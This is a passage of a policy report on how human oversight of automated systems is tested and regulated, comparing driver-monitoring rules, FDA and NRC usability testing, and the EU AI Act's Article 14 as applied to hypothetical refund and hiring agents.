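Both procedures now have a counterpart outside EU law. In March 2026, UNECE's members voted 35 to none to adopt UN Regulation No 182 on drowsiness warnings (GlobalAutoRegs, *Driver Drowsiness and Attention Warning (DDAW) System*), and by the same margin adopted UN Regulation No 183 on distraction warnings (GlobalAutoRegs, *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems*). UNECE based each regulation on the corresponding EU rule. Both are expected to take effect on 20 October 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Status and entry-into-force of UN Regulation proposals* (2026).

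Euro NCAP, a European programme that gives new cars star ratings, goes further than the law. It cannot keep a car off the market, but many manufacturers design their cars to score well. According to Auto Express's *Euro NCAP car crash safety ratings*, drowsiness and distraction alerts were worth two points under the old scheme and are worth 25 from 2026. Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026) explains how a car earns these points.

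| | EU distraction rule | Euro NCAP |
|---|---|---|
| One long look away | 3.5 or 6 seconds, mostly downwards | 3 to 4 seconds, including at side windows, mirrors and a passenger's face |
| Repeated short looks | No requirement | 10 seconds in total within any 30 seconds |
| Phone use | No separate test | Phone on the lap, on the dashboard or held at the steering wheel, among other places |
| Response | A warning | A warning, and earlier help from the car's safety systems |
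| False alarms | Manufacturers have to minimise them | A tester also notes irrelevant warnings on public roads |

Euro NCAP also tries to make its tests harder to predict. A representative told Auto Express that under the old approach "there is a formula to get five stars". Under its *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026), Euro NCAP randomly selects for testing at least half of the places where a manufacturer says its system can detect a long or repeated look unrelated to driving. The test driver also wears a randomly chosen accessory, such as a cap, sunglasses or a face mask. Euro NCAP can withhold a feature's points if drivers would have serious trouble accepting it on the road, for example because it keeps interrupting them while they are watching the traffic.

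The current version of Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* only requires manufacturers to report the detection rates their systems achieve. A draft with the same title (2024) made points depend on minimum detection rates. Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Dossier Guidance* (2025) gives indicative figures, suggesting that a system should detect 80% of most kinds of long look away from the road, 60% of repeated short looks and 40% of drowsy episodes. It also suggests a limit of one false alert per 20 hours of driving for each kind of distraction.

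Euro NCAP in effect gives more credit for coping with an inattentive driver than for trying to make the driver attentive again. Warnings earn at most 7.5 of the 25 points, and the other 17.5 are for what the car does once it detects an inattentive driver. If the driver is looking away, for instance, the collision warning or automatic braking has to start at least 0.2 seconds earlier than it would for an attentive driver. At 80 km/h, a car travels 4.4 metres in that time. A car that offers both kinds of response may even stop giving distraction warnings for the rest of the journey once the driver has acknowledged the first one.

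Five more points depend on the controls. The horn, hazard lights and indicators need physical controls in expected places, so the driver can find them by touch. A touch area on a screen generally has to measure at least 10 by 10 millimetres. These rules apply to the interface itself and aim to reduce the driver's need to look away from the road.

### Testing the monitor or testing the driver

The parent EU law (EUR-Lex) defines a distraction warning system as one that "helps the driver to continue to pay attention to the traffic situation" and warns a distracted driver. The spot-check covers only the warning, not whether it makes the driver pay more attention to traffic.

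In the drowsiness study and Euro NCAP's checks, too, participants get tired or look at their knees, and the testers score the car. None of these tests measures how drivers respond to an unexpected hazard. A monitoring system could therefore pass them all even if most of the people it judged attentive would fail to notice a hazard.

Gaze is an easily recorded proxy for attention, but it cannot show whether a driver's mind is on the road, as UNECE acknowledges in Regulation 171. Hands on the steering wheel are an even weaker proxy. Mütze notes that in some cars, a weight attached to the wheel registers as someone holding it.

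Drivers can also satisfy a proxy without intending to cheat. *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, which draws on interviews with users of Tesla's assistance systems, quotes a driver who sometimes "forgot to do the nudging" while listening to music or talking on the phone, and lost the assistance as a result. This driver seems to have treated the nudge as a chore that kept the system running. Another driver, who apparently was not distracted, also lost the assistance because they found it hard to show the car that their hands were on the wheel without accidentally switching the system off.

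### Eyes on the obstacle, hands on the wheel

Researchers have directly tested whether a driver who looks attentive will respond to a hazard. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor et al., 2018) reports three test-track experiments with 106 drivers, who supervised a car that drove itself very reliably for 30 minutes. Then the vehicle in front moved out of the lane and revealed an obstacle, either a stationary car or a garbage bag.

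Reminders to supervise kept drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Even so, 21 of the 76 drivers in the main result (28%) hit the obstacle while looking at it. Explicit instructions about the system's limits and the driver's responsibilities did not prevent these crashes either. Victor and colleagues conclude that the drivers had wrong expectations about what the car would do. On their account, being engaged partly means understanding that one has to act, which neither a camera nor a steering sensor can detect.

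In terms of the five links of oversight, the obstacle was visible and the drivers were looking at it, but some did not understand in time that they had to respond. Driver monitoring would not have warned these drivers, because they were doing everything it checks for.

The result does not give a crash rate for ordinary roads. Some participants may have assumed that researchers on a test track would keep them safe, and a garbage bag does not look as dangerous as a car. Half an hour of nearly perfect driving is also a demanding test, but a realistic one, since good assistance systems often go much longer without a mistake.

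A more recent simulator study, *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (2026), supports this. It compared manual driving with supervising a car that steers and controls its own speed (known in the industry as "Level 2" assistance). It found no consistent difference in when drivers first looked at a hazard, so a gaze test would have shown little difference between the two groups. But in the three situations where the hazard became real, drivers who were supervising made their first relevant manoeuvre significantly later and had less time left before a collision.

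Drivers' gaze can also deteriorate. *Asynchrony of directional auditory warnings and visual information* (November 2025) cites evidence that drivers of hands-off cars spread their gaze more widely, look less at the centre of the road and glance less often at safety-critical areas. It argues for warnings that direct drivers' attention to the hazard's location instead of only alerting them that one exists. Such warnings could address part of the problem Victor and colleagues found. But the car can only point to hazards it has detected, so these warnings don't help with silent faults.

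### Ratings, habits and crash records

In the United States, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, rates the safeguards in assisted-driving systems. Its *Automation safeguards test and rating protocol* is based on the principle that a system must ensure that drivers have their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel or ready to take it. IIHS also checks whether alerts escalate if the driver doesn't respond.

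In the first IIHS ratings, one of 14 systems was rated "acceptable", two "marginal" and 11 "poor", according to CollisionWeek's *IIHS Says First Partial Driving Automation Ratings Show Vehicle Manufacturers Have Work* (2024). The acceptable one was Lexus's Teammate. IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* reports that in each category, at least one system did well, so the institute expected quick improvements, some through simple software updates. The two Tesla systems ran software from before the company's December 2023 recall, so their ratings do not show how well the recall remedy worked.

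These ratings assess the safeguards, not how drivers behave with them over time. Mütze cites two 2021 studies on that question. Dunn and colleagues found that drivers experienced with assisted driving were almost twice as likely to drive distracted with the assistance on as when driving manually. Reagan and colleagues found that drivers became more likely to disengage the longer they had used the systems. They were more likely to take both hands off the wheel or handle a phone than when driving manually. If habits change this way over weeks or months, a single session with new users will overstate how well people later supervise the system.

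IIHS (2024) found little evidence in crash records or insurance data that partial automation prevents collisions. The clearest evidence came from BMW and Nissan cars that had been on the road for several years. The Highway Loss Data Institute, a sister organisation, had studied these cars in 2021, and a new IIHS analysis confirmed that partial automation gave them no additional safety benefit. IIHS president David Harkey compared partial automation to power windows and heated seats.

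The studies measure whether cars with partial automation crash less, and monitoring is only one part of such a car, so the results don't show that driver monitoring fails. A good monitoring system might prevent some of the crashes that the automation would otherwise cause, even if the total number of crashes stayed the same. To isolate the effect of monitoring, researchers would need to compare similar cars with stronger and weaker monitoring.

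Crash recorders could eventually provide better data. GlobalAutoRegs' *Comments on GRSG/2026/38* summarises a 2026 proposal for them to store whether the distraction warning system was on, the seconds since its last warning, and the time since an assistance system last warned a disengaged driver. Investigators could then see how often a crash follows a warning that came too late or that the driver ignored. They would still need records from uneventful journeys to find out how often warnings prevent crashes.

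### The case for warnings

Warnings could still prevent crashes without improving anyone's understanding of the automation, if they shorten drivers' glances away from the road. A driver looking at a phone in their lap cannot see an obstacle, however well they understand the car. Mütze cites a 2006 study of everyday driving by Klauer and colleagues, in which glances of more than two seconds away from the road at least doubled the risk of a crash or near-crash.

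Victor and colleagues' experiment partly supports this reply. The reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road, and 55 of the 76 drivers avoided the obstacle. Drivers must watch the road to supervise the car well, although watching is not enough, and a regulator can reasonably require the car to check that they do.

The legal limits weaken this argument, though. If glances become dangerous after two seconds, a system that first warns after 3.5 seconds misses many dangerous glances, and one that waits 6 seconds misses more. At 130 km/h, a driver could look down for 3.4 seconds and travel 123 metres without getting a warning. Mütze therefore wanted Regulation 171 to set its limit at two seconds, or at least at 3.5 instead of 5. A shorter limit would produce more warnings, some of which would annoy drivers who had a good reason to look away. Choosing the right limit would require measuring both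 crashes and annoyance, and neither EU procedure requires manufacturers to do such a study.

### Monitoring the person who watches the agent

The refund company could copy the car makers and install a camera that checks whether its employee is looking at the dashboard. It could also log mouse clicks, or how long each record stays open. A certifier could then test this monitoring much as the Commission tests a car's. Ten employees who had no part in developing the software would work until they were tired, and the certifier would count how many of their lapses the monitoring detected.

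Such a test would be worth having because an unattended dashboard is dangerous. False alarms would also need a limit, since an employee who gets pointless reminders will learn to dismiss them. At the rate Euro NCAP suggests for distraction alerts, an overseer working eight-hour shifts would get one false alert every two and a half shifts. The company should also follow the Commission in restricting what the monitoring records, because an employee whose manager can review every glance has more reason to worry about being recorded than a driver alone in a car. Under the EU rules, neither warning system may rely on identifying the driver, and each may keep only the data it needs to work.

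Euro NCAP's most useful idea for agents may be to change what the machine does when the person supervising it stops paying attention. If the employee had not looked at the dashboard for ten minutes, the agent could start asking for approval of every refund over €50 instead of €200. This would limit the damage even if reminders didn't work.

But the company could not use the monitoring results to claim that its employee catches wrong refunds. The camera would record the employee as attentive even if they read the line about the unreturned shoes and moved on because the agent had been right all morning. Only a user test could show how often that happens.

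## Which regulators already test interfaces on the people who will use them?

In the United States, the regulators of medical devices and nuclear power plants both review tests that companies run to see how well people perform with an interface. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) checks whether nurses and patients can operate a device without making a dangerous mistake. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) checks whether a crew can use the control room to keep a plant safe.

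### Fifteen people from each group of users

FDA's guidance *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016) sets out the basic method for medical devices, though manufacturers can use another approach that satisfies the law. FDA revised the guidance in August 2026, but Research Collective, a consultancy, reports that the revision changed definitions and paperwork and left the process largely as it was. Several of the new definitions follow IEC 62366-1, the international standard for the usability engineering of medical devices. It describes a process for finding and reducing the risks of using a device, alongside the manufacturer's other risk management.

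The manufacturer first lists the critical tasks, those that could cause serious harm if a user does them wrongly or not at all. FDA bases this classification on how severe the harm would be, because the probability of a user's mistake is very hard to estimate. Many mistakes are noticed only when somebody watches people use the device.

The manufacturer can test the design informally while it is still changing. The final test, which FDA calls human factors validation, uses the finished interface and covers every critical task. Conditions must be realistic, with dim light, competing alarms or interruptions if real users would face them. Participants must resemble the intended users, and the manufacturer's own employees can take part only in rare cases.

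Participants get the training real users would get, and then a break of an hour or even several days, so that the test allows for forgetting. During the test, nobody helps them or asks them to think aloud. They can read the instructions, but nobody tells them to. Afterwards, a tester interviews them about every mistake and every "close call", in which a participant had difficulty but recovered before any harm occurred.

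The FDA recommends at least 15 test participants from each distinct group of users, so a pump for both nurses and patients would need at least 30. The minimum of 15 comes from a 2003 study by Faulkner, in which 60 people with varying computer experience used the same software. Faulkner compared how many of the software's known problems would show up in samples of different sizes.

| People in the sample | Problems found on average | Problems found by the worst sample |
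|---|---|---|
| 5 | 86% | 55% |
| 10 | 95% | 82% |
| 15 | 97% | 90% |
| 20 | 98% | 95% |
| 30 | 99% | 97% |

Each participant beyond 15 adds little. The FDA calls 15 a practical minimum and accepts that no formula gives the correct number, since users differ and subtle problems take more people to find. If each user has a 10% chance of making a mistake, a test with 15 people has a 79% chance of revealing it. If each user's chance of making the mistake is 1%, the test's chance of revealing it falls to 14%.

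### Causes instead of a pass mark

The EU's drowsiness test has a numerical threshold, but FDA sets none for use errors. The manufacturer has to trace each error to its cause and ask whether a better design would prevent it. A single participant's mistake can therefore lead to a redesign, while the same mistake by several people may not. FDA illustrates this with invented examples:

| What happened in the test | Cause | What follows |
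|---|---|---|
| A user ignored a warning that the device was overheating | Earlier false alarms had taught the user not to believe it | Reduce the false alarms and test again |
| Several users did not disinfect a finger before pricking it | Habit, since they knew the risk and had read the warning | Accept the remaining risk, because a new design would probably not help |
| A user did not check a part's expiry date | The user did not expect expired parts in a test | Treat it as an artefact of the test and change nothing |

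This approach makes statistical sense because 15 people are too few to measure an error rate. If none of them makes a particular mistake, the true rate could still be as high as 18% (at 95% confidence). A pass mark could also do harm. If it required 95% of users to succeed, a manufacturer could leave a deadly but easily corrected flaw in place because only one user in 20 ran into it.

Much depends on judgement, and the manufacturer has an interest in explaining errors away. FDA tries to limit this by treating a large number of "artefacts" as a sign that the test was unrealistic and may have to be repeated. A manufacturer that leaves a serious use error in place must show that reducing it further is impossible or impractical, and that the device's benefits outweigh the risk. FDA does not accept a promise to fix a known flaw in the next version, or to add training, unless the manufacturer has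 data showing that the training works.

Even so, a hospital could not learn from a successful test how often its nurses will make mistakes. This matters more for agents. The refund company needs to know roughly how many of its two wrong refunds a day the employee will miss, and an analysis of causes does not provide that number.

### From a confusing screen to a second test

The FDA's most detailed example, also hypothetical, involves an infusion pump, which delivers fluid through a tube into a patient. Users sometimes have to purge the tube by running fluid through it, and they must disconnect the patient first. In the example, three participants started the purge without disconnecting the patient.

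The testers saw the mistakes but could not tell why they happened. In the interviews, the three participants who made them said that the way the screen showed the purge options had confused them. Two others, who had made no mistake, raised the same problem, and all five suggested improvements. The manufacturer redesigned the screen and tested it again. This time nobody made the mistake or reported any confusion about the task, and no new problems appeared.

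The second result is stronger evidence if the mistake was common before the redesign. Suppose each test had 15 participants and the redesign achieved nothing. If each person still had a 20% chance of making the mistake, all 15 would avoid it only 3.5% of the time. If the chance were 10%, all 15 would avoid it 21% of the time, so luck would be a plausible explanation. The interviews help because they show whether participants are still confused.

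In another FDA example, which is closer to an agent's stop control, a user wants to pause a device's alarm briefly but switches it off permanently. The symbol is labeled "silence," a word that has meant different things on different equipment. FDA suggests removing the word, asking for confirmation before the device turns the alarm off permanently, and then testing again. A purely technical test would have found nothing wrong, since both alarm controls worked. An agent's "pause" button could cause the same problem if some users expect it to stop the current task and others expect it only to block new ones.

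### Which devices need a new test?

In May 2026, FDA issued separate guidance on which results a manufacturer should submit. FDA's industry briefing, *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026), explains the guidance with examples. An infusion pump whose monochrome display is replaced with a colour touchscreen needs a new validation study, because the interface is complex, critical tasks change and users are known to have made errors with it. A new single-use lancet for drawing blood also involves critical tasks, but it is simple and resembles devices already on the market, so its manufacturer can submit a written justification instead of test data.

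In *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information in Medical*, Lenz (2026) points out that FDA and manufacturers may disagree about which of the new categories a complex but familiar interface belongs in. Lenz also advises companies to have their test results ready even if they think they don't have to submit them. The categories determine only what manufacturers submit to FDA, and manufacturers are still expected to consider human factors while developing every device.

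One of the briefing's examples would be a poor precedent for AI agents. In it, a manufacturer improves the algorithm of software that detects lesions in the gut without changing the interface, and FDA asks only for a conclusion and a short summary, reasoning that the change does not affect human factors. But doctors may check a detector less carefully once it is nearly always right, a problem Endsley calls the automation conundrum. If a regulator of AI agents copied this rule, a provider could replace the model without anyone testing whether overseers still catch its mistakes.

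### A real crew in a simulated plant

NRC staff review control rooms using the *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model*, or NUREG-0711 (O'Hara, Higgins and colleagues, 2012). Its main user test is "integrated system validation", which checks whether the equipment, software and people together can operate the plant safely. The reasoning behind this test goes back to *Integrated System Validation*, in which O'Hara, Stubler and colleagues (1997) argued that reliable components do not guarantee a reliable system, because its performance depends on how all the parts, including the operators, work together.

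A company applying for approval can send NRC a test plan containing the full scenarios, performance measures and acceptance criteria. Reviewing the plan before the test makes it harder for the company to choose criteria that make its results look good. This advance review is optional, and the company can instead submit finished results with a description of its method. NRC staff may watch the trials.

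The crew works in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces the control room and the plant's responses. Scenarios range from an ordinary start-up to a loss of power or a coolant leak, and include failures of the alarms and displays. Some require the crew to monitor an important automatic system. Others present a sudden burst of signals after a quiet period, or are designed to provoke mistakes to see whether the crew can recover. The NRC warns companies not to favour scenarios that are familiar, easy to run or likely to end well.

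One example in NUREG-0711 is close to a silent fault. In some reactors, a ruptured tube can let radioactive water leak into the part of the plant that should stay clean. Radiation monitors normally detect this. If they have failed too, the crew sees only slight changes in pressure and water level, which could have other causes. Procedures may not be enough, and the operators have to work out what is wrong from their understanding of the plant.

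Testers measure whether the plant stays within acceptable limits and how the operators carry out their tasks. They also assess the operators' workload and situation awareness, which is how well the operators understand what the plant is doing. Data can come from the simulator, video recordings, questionnaires and rating scales.

If a result misses its acceptance criterion, the company records a "human engineering discrepancy". It must then assess whether the problem needs correcting and, if so, find a solution and verify that it is in place. NRC's method therefore uses criteria set in advance to detect problems, and an analysis of each problem to decide what to do about it. A regulator of agents could also combine numerical criteria with an analysis of causes.

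### Do good results predict safe use?

The case for both kinds of test rests more on reasoning than on a record of correct predictions. FDA's evidence for using 15 participants compares how many problems small and larger groups find in the same study. To learn how many more problems would appear in a busy hospital, researchers would have to compare test results with what happened after the devices went on sale. That comparison would be difficult for control rooms because serious accidents are so rare.

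In 1997, O'Hara and colleagues set four conditions for drawing conclusions about a real plant from a test. The equipment, people and events must represent real operation, the measures must capture the performance that matters, the procedure must not distort the results, and the data must support the statistical conclusion. They also recognised that such tests have limits and wanted a safety review to combine several kinds of evaluation.

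Practitioners have had trouble meeting these conditions. In the NEA's *Human Factors Validation of Nuclear Power Plant Control Room Designs and Modifications* (2017), the proceedings of an international workshop, John O'Hara lists recurring problems. Test teams were unsure how much testing was enough and how many scenarios they needed. They struggled to set pass criteria for mental states such as situation awareness, and to reach a single conclusion from many measures and scenarios. Crews were sometimes unfamiliar with the simulator. A design validated in the United States might also give different results with crews in South Korea.

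Taking part in a test can change how people behave. FDA warns that participants in early trials may be unrealistically well trained, capable or careful, and a final test carries some of the same risk. The rules against coaching and the break after training reduce the problem, but people who know they are in a test still have reason to expect something to go wrong.

Short sessions make it especially hard to test whether people catch rare faults. If 15 refund employees each worked for an hour at the agent's normal error rate, they would see fewer than four wrong refunds between them. The tester could plant more, but employees who see a mistake every few minutes may watch more closely than they would at work.

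### What could an agent test copy?

Much of the medical method would transfer easily. The refund company could list its critical tasks, such as refusing a wrong payment or cancelling one before the money leaves. It could recruit people like its real overseers, give them only the normal training, and wait some time before testing them on the finished dashboard. If several misunderstood the same screen, the company would redesign it and test again.

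A certification scheme for agent oversight interfaces could adopt the NRC's written criteria and its scenarios in which the interface itself fails. For example, the dashboard might stop updating without any warning, or many approval prompts might arrive at once after a quiet morning.

NRC is also adapting how much it reviews. NUREG-0711 was written for large conventional reactors, and NRC's *Development of Scalable Human Factors Engineering Review Plans* (2026) warns that using it unchanged could misplace the emphasis in reviews of newer designs. Some of these designs may run almost entirely by themselves, and their safety case may not rely on any human action. The new guidance directs reviewers towards the human actions that matter most for safety. This suggests that providers of AI agents should have to test human oversight if they cite it as a safeguard, and show that any other safeguards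 they rely on work.

Other features depend on conditions that many agents don't meet. An infusion pump has a fairly stable set of tasks, so its manufacturer can list the critical ones. The refund agent is similar. But a general-purpose agent might book travel and then edit a database, and no list would cover everything its overseer may have to catch.

Reactor operators hold licences and receive regular retraining, so a test crew can represent the people who will run the plant. An agent's overseer could be a specialist or a beginner. Testing each group separately, as the FDA recommends, would work for a company with two or three kinds of overseer but would be much harder for a product that anyone can buy.

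A realistic test is far easier to set up for the refund employee than for a nuclear crew. The employee already works at a screen, so a tester can use the real dashboard and replay old requests instead of building a copy of a control room. But a nuclear simulator can calculate how the plant will respond to whatever the crew does. An agent may respond to a correction by trying another route, and the websites and people it deals with will respond too. A replay of old decisions can't show whether an overseer could keep up with these changes.

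## What does the EU AI Act's human oversight article require, and how is it checked?

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The Act classes some AI agents as high-risk. Article 14 mentions "human-machine interface tools", so the law covers the oversight interface, but the article contains no test procedure.

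### Which agents does Article 14 cover?

An AI system can be high-risk in two ways. It can serve a sensitive purpose listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, education, credit scoring, policing or border control. Or it can be a product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of a product, if a law listed in Annex I covers the product and requires an outside body to assess it.

The refund agent fits neither description, and neither do most coding agents or office agents that book travel and file documents. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) cites a European Commission estimate that 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk. The classification depends mainly on a system's purpose and much less on the damage it could do, so Article 14 covers an agent that only ranks job applicants but may not cover one that can delete a company's entire customer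 database.

Suppose the refund company also has a hiring agent that reads and scores applications, invites some applicants to an interview and rejects the rest. Article 14 covers this agent, which one recruiter oversees through a dashboard.

Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), an agent that can do any kind of office work counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising shows the agent screening CVs.

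If the final guidelines keep this rule, Article 14 will apply to many more agents than the list in Annex III suggests. The rule also lets providers exclude hiring, lending and similar uses in all their documents and marketing instead of improving their interfaces, which would cost more. The guidelines are not binding, though, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

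Excluding a use can shift the oversight duty to somebody else. A company that builds its own CV-sifting agent on a general platform can become that agent's provider, as Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) explains. The company then has to make sure people can oversee the agent, even if the platform's developer designed most of the screen.

Adding a human reviewer does not take an agent out of the high-risk category. The law firm Arthur Cox notes that the Commission's draft treats human oversight as a requirement for high-risk systems, not a reason to exempt them. Dividing the agent into smaller parts may not exempt it either. According to another firm, Cuatrecasas, the Act's exemptions for less risky systems do not apply to one part of an agentic system if the parts together materially influence a decision about an individual.

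Laux and Ruschemeier see a gap in those exemptions. One of them covers systems that are not meant to influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. If the reviewer relies too much on such a system, it will influence the decision anyway. But a provider that has judged its own system exempt has no duty under Article 14 to address this.

### New dates, same article

Article 14 does not apply yet. In July 2026, the EU adopted an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027.

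The amendment did not change the article's wording. The European Commission's *Article 14* comes from an edition that marks every amended passage, and nothing in it is marked. An agent on the market before the cut-off date is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

Article 14 may apply only in part, or not at all, to some products. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces a new provision that lets the Commission limit several requirements, including Article 14, where a product's own safety law protects people at least as well. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify the details. Cars belong to a separate group of products to which Article 14 does not apply directly, so vehicle law still governs the oversight of assisted driving.

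### Five abilities and how to observe them

Article 14(4) lists five things overseers must be able to do. Together with the requirement for interface tools, they match the five links of oversight fairly well. The table applies them to the hiring agent.

| Article 14(4) | What a tester could observe | What is hard to test |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it | The recruiter notices that the agent has started rejecting everyone with a foreign degree | How much understanding is enough |
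| (b) Remain aware of automation bias | The recruiter is no more likely to reject a good applicant when the agent recommends it | Awareness itself |
| (c) Interpret the output correctly | The recruiter can explain what a score of 62 means | Whether an output is unfair, if people disagree about fairness |
| (d) Disregard, override or reverse the output | The recruiter overrules a wrong score, and the applicant gets an invitation | Whether the recruiter would dare to do this at work |
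| (e) Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | The agent stops without leaving applications half processed | What counts as a safe state |

The requirement on automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a system's output, is the hardest to test. Laux and Ruschemeier believe it is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, and the Act names no other. It requires only that overseers can "remain aware" of the tendency. A recruiter could pass a quiz about automation bias and still approve 200 rejections without reading them, while one who had never heard the term could check every application carefully.

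Testing behaviour makes more sense. One group of recruiters could judge a set of applications without the agent, while a similar group judges the same applications with the agent's recommendations, some of which are deliberately wrong. If recruiters rejected 10% of good applicants unaided and 35% when the agent wrongly recommended rejection, the 25-point difference would measure over-reliance.

Such a test also has to count how often people discount good recommendations. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that measures against automation bias can cause this, and they think the Act even gives providers an incentive to encourage it, for example by displaying doubts about every output. A recruiter who distrusts everything the agent produces would do very well on a test that counted only the agent's mistakes that people missed, but would get little use from the agent.

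Automation bias is even harder to prove after something has gone wrong. A single bad decision doesn't prove it, because careful people make mistakes too. Repeating the recruiter's work as an experiment would probably cost too much for a court case. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore expect courts to rely on experts who review the working conditions, including the times at which people made their decisions. If the log shows that the recruiter approved 200 rejections in ten minutes, or one every three seconds, an expert has reason to doubt that the recruiter read them, even without an experiment.

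Sometimes nobody can say what the right decision was, so a tester cannot easily score the overseer's response as right or wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example from Langer, Baum and Schlicker, in which a provider defines fairness as selecting each group at a rate of at least 80% of the most successful group's rate. If ten women and ten men apply and the system selects three women and four men, the women's rate is 75% of the men's, which misses the provider's target. But selecting one more woman would have made the rates equal, and the overseer may reasonably conclude that the process was fair. EU discrimination law does not adopt the provider's threshold.

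This problem limits tests of oversight but does not rule them out. The hiring agent will also make mistakes that nobody disputes, such as rejecting an applicant for lacking a licence listed on page two of the CV. A tester can plant such mistakes and leave the disputed cases for a separate review.

Article 14(5) adds a more concrete rule for systems that identify people remotely, such as by recognising faces in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can waive this rule as disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum.

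An inspector can easily check that two people signed off on a match, but the value of the second signature depends on how independently the second person judged it. If each person misses 10% of false matches and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only 1% of them. If the second person simply trusts the first, or both trust the software, the share missed by both stays close to 10%.

### Does "effectively overseen" demand a result?

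A provider could respond to Article 14 by putting a warning about automation bias in the manual and a reminder on the dashboard. This may not be enough, because it is legally unsettled whether the Act requires oversight that works or only reasonable measures to make it possible.

Article 14 can be read as requiring either a result or an effort. People must be able to oversee the system "effectively", which suggests a result. But human oversight "shall aim to" prevent or minimise risks, and the provider must enable overseers only "as appropriate and proportionate", which suggests an effort. UNECE's rules for assisted driving use similar wording and explain how an authority should verify each kind of requirement, but Article 14 comes with no such explanation.

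Laux and Ruschemeier argue for the stricter reading. They see a considerable risk that providers will treat the duty as only requiring them to tell overseers that automation bias exists. In their view, the word "effectively" sets the legal standard, and it would be meaningless if nobody assessed whether the measures worked.

There is good reason not to hold providers responsible for every mistake a recruiter misses. The provider does not employ the recruiter and cannot make sure that the recruiter is rested, honest and interested in the job, so it would be unfair to fine it for a lapse it could not have prevented. The Act also requires only that people *can* oversee the system. This is the best argument against testing too, but it is much weaker there, because the provider can only find out whether people can oversee the system by having some of them try. A provider could show that a representative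 group of recruiters catches most planted mistakes under stated conditions, without promising that every recruiter always will.

A data protection ruling suggests that the Court of Justice may examine how much a person actually influences a decision. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, about a German credit-scoring company, the Court considered how heavily a lender's decision relied on an automated score. The person handling the loan could formally decide otherwise, but that did not settle the matter. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a company could comply with the AI Act's oversight rules and still be making automated decisions under data protection law. The ruling does not interpret Article 14, but a court that took the same approach would ask what the recruiter contributes in practice.

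### The provider designs, the deployer staffs

Article 14 applies to providers, who can build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. *Human oversight for high-risk AI systems* (2026), from the German engineering association VDE, explains that deployers must also follow the provider's instructions and suspend the system if it poses certain risks.

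This division does not match the causes of automation bias. According to the research that Laux and Ruschemeier review, these include the design of the interface and the information on it, which the provider controls. They also include workload, training, fatigue, the work environment and whether people have to answer for their decisions. The deployer controls most of these, yet Article 26 does not mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that deployers should share the duty anyway, because the competence and support that Article 26 requires only make sense in light of Article 14.

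Because of the split, a good test result can easily become irrelevant. The hiring agent's provider might test its dashboard with recruiters who handle 40 applications in an eight-hour day, or 12 minutes each. If a deployer then assigns 400 a day to one recruiter, the recruiter has only 72 seconds for each. When the recruiter misses something, each company could blame the other.

The provider could prevent this by stating the tested workload as a limit in its instructions. The deployer would then have to stay within that limit, and an inspector could check the company's logs against it. The Act does not spell out this solution, but it fits the existing duties and resembles a certificate that applies only under particular conditions of use.

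### Who checks?

Before a provider can sell a high-risk system, it must complete a conformity assessment covering Article 14 and the other requirements. Who carries out the assessment depends on the type of system.

| Type of system | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|
| Most Annex III uses, including hiring | The provider |
| Biometric systems in Annex III | The provider can do it if it has fully applied the relevant harmonised standards; otherwise an outside body |
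| Annex I products | Usually the outside body that assesses the product under its own safety law |

The EU calls these outside bodies "notified bodies". None would assess the hiring agent, so the provider would decide for itself whether its dashboard allows effective oversight. It would put its assessment of the oversight measures in the technical documentation, declare that the system complies and add the CE mark. Unlike a car maker, it could then start selling the agent without an authority's approval.

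National market surveillance authorities check systems after they are on the market. They can demand the documentation and order corrections, and a provider that breaches its obligations risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But if the documentation only describes the dashboard, the authorities will not learn how many wrong rejections recruiters miss.

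Article 9, on risk management, provides the best legal argument for requiring a numerical threshold for human oversight. It requires providers to test high-risk systems before sale, partly to ensure that they meet the Act's requirements, including Article 14. The tests must use metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that the provider has defined in advance. For example, the provider of a hiring agent could decide before testing that recruiters must catch at least 80% of planted mistakes. The NRC's advance criteria for control rooms serve the same purpose.

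But Article 9 lets the provider choose the metrics, as long as they suit the system's purpose. A provider could meet a strict threshold for the accuracy of the agent's scores and check the oversight interface only against a short list of features. The Act therefore allows a user test but doesn't clearly require one. Most providers will look to the technical standards and official guidance to find out what is enough.

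### The draft standard on human oversight

The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC are writing harmonised standards for the AI Act. These are voluntary, but if a provider follows one, authorities presume that its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers (a "presumption of conformity"). The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, describes this as a long-standing arrangement in which laws set essential requirements and standards supply the technical details.

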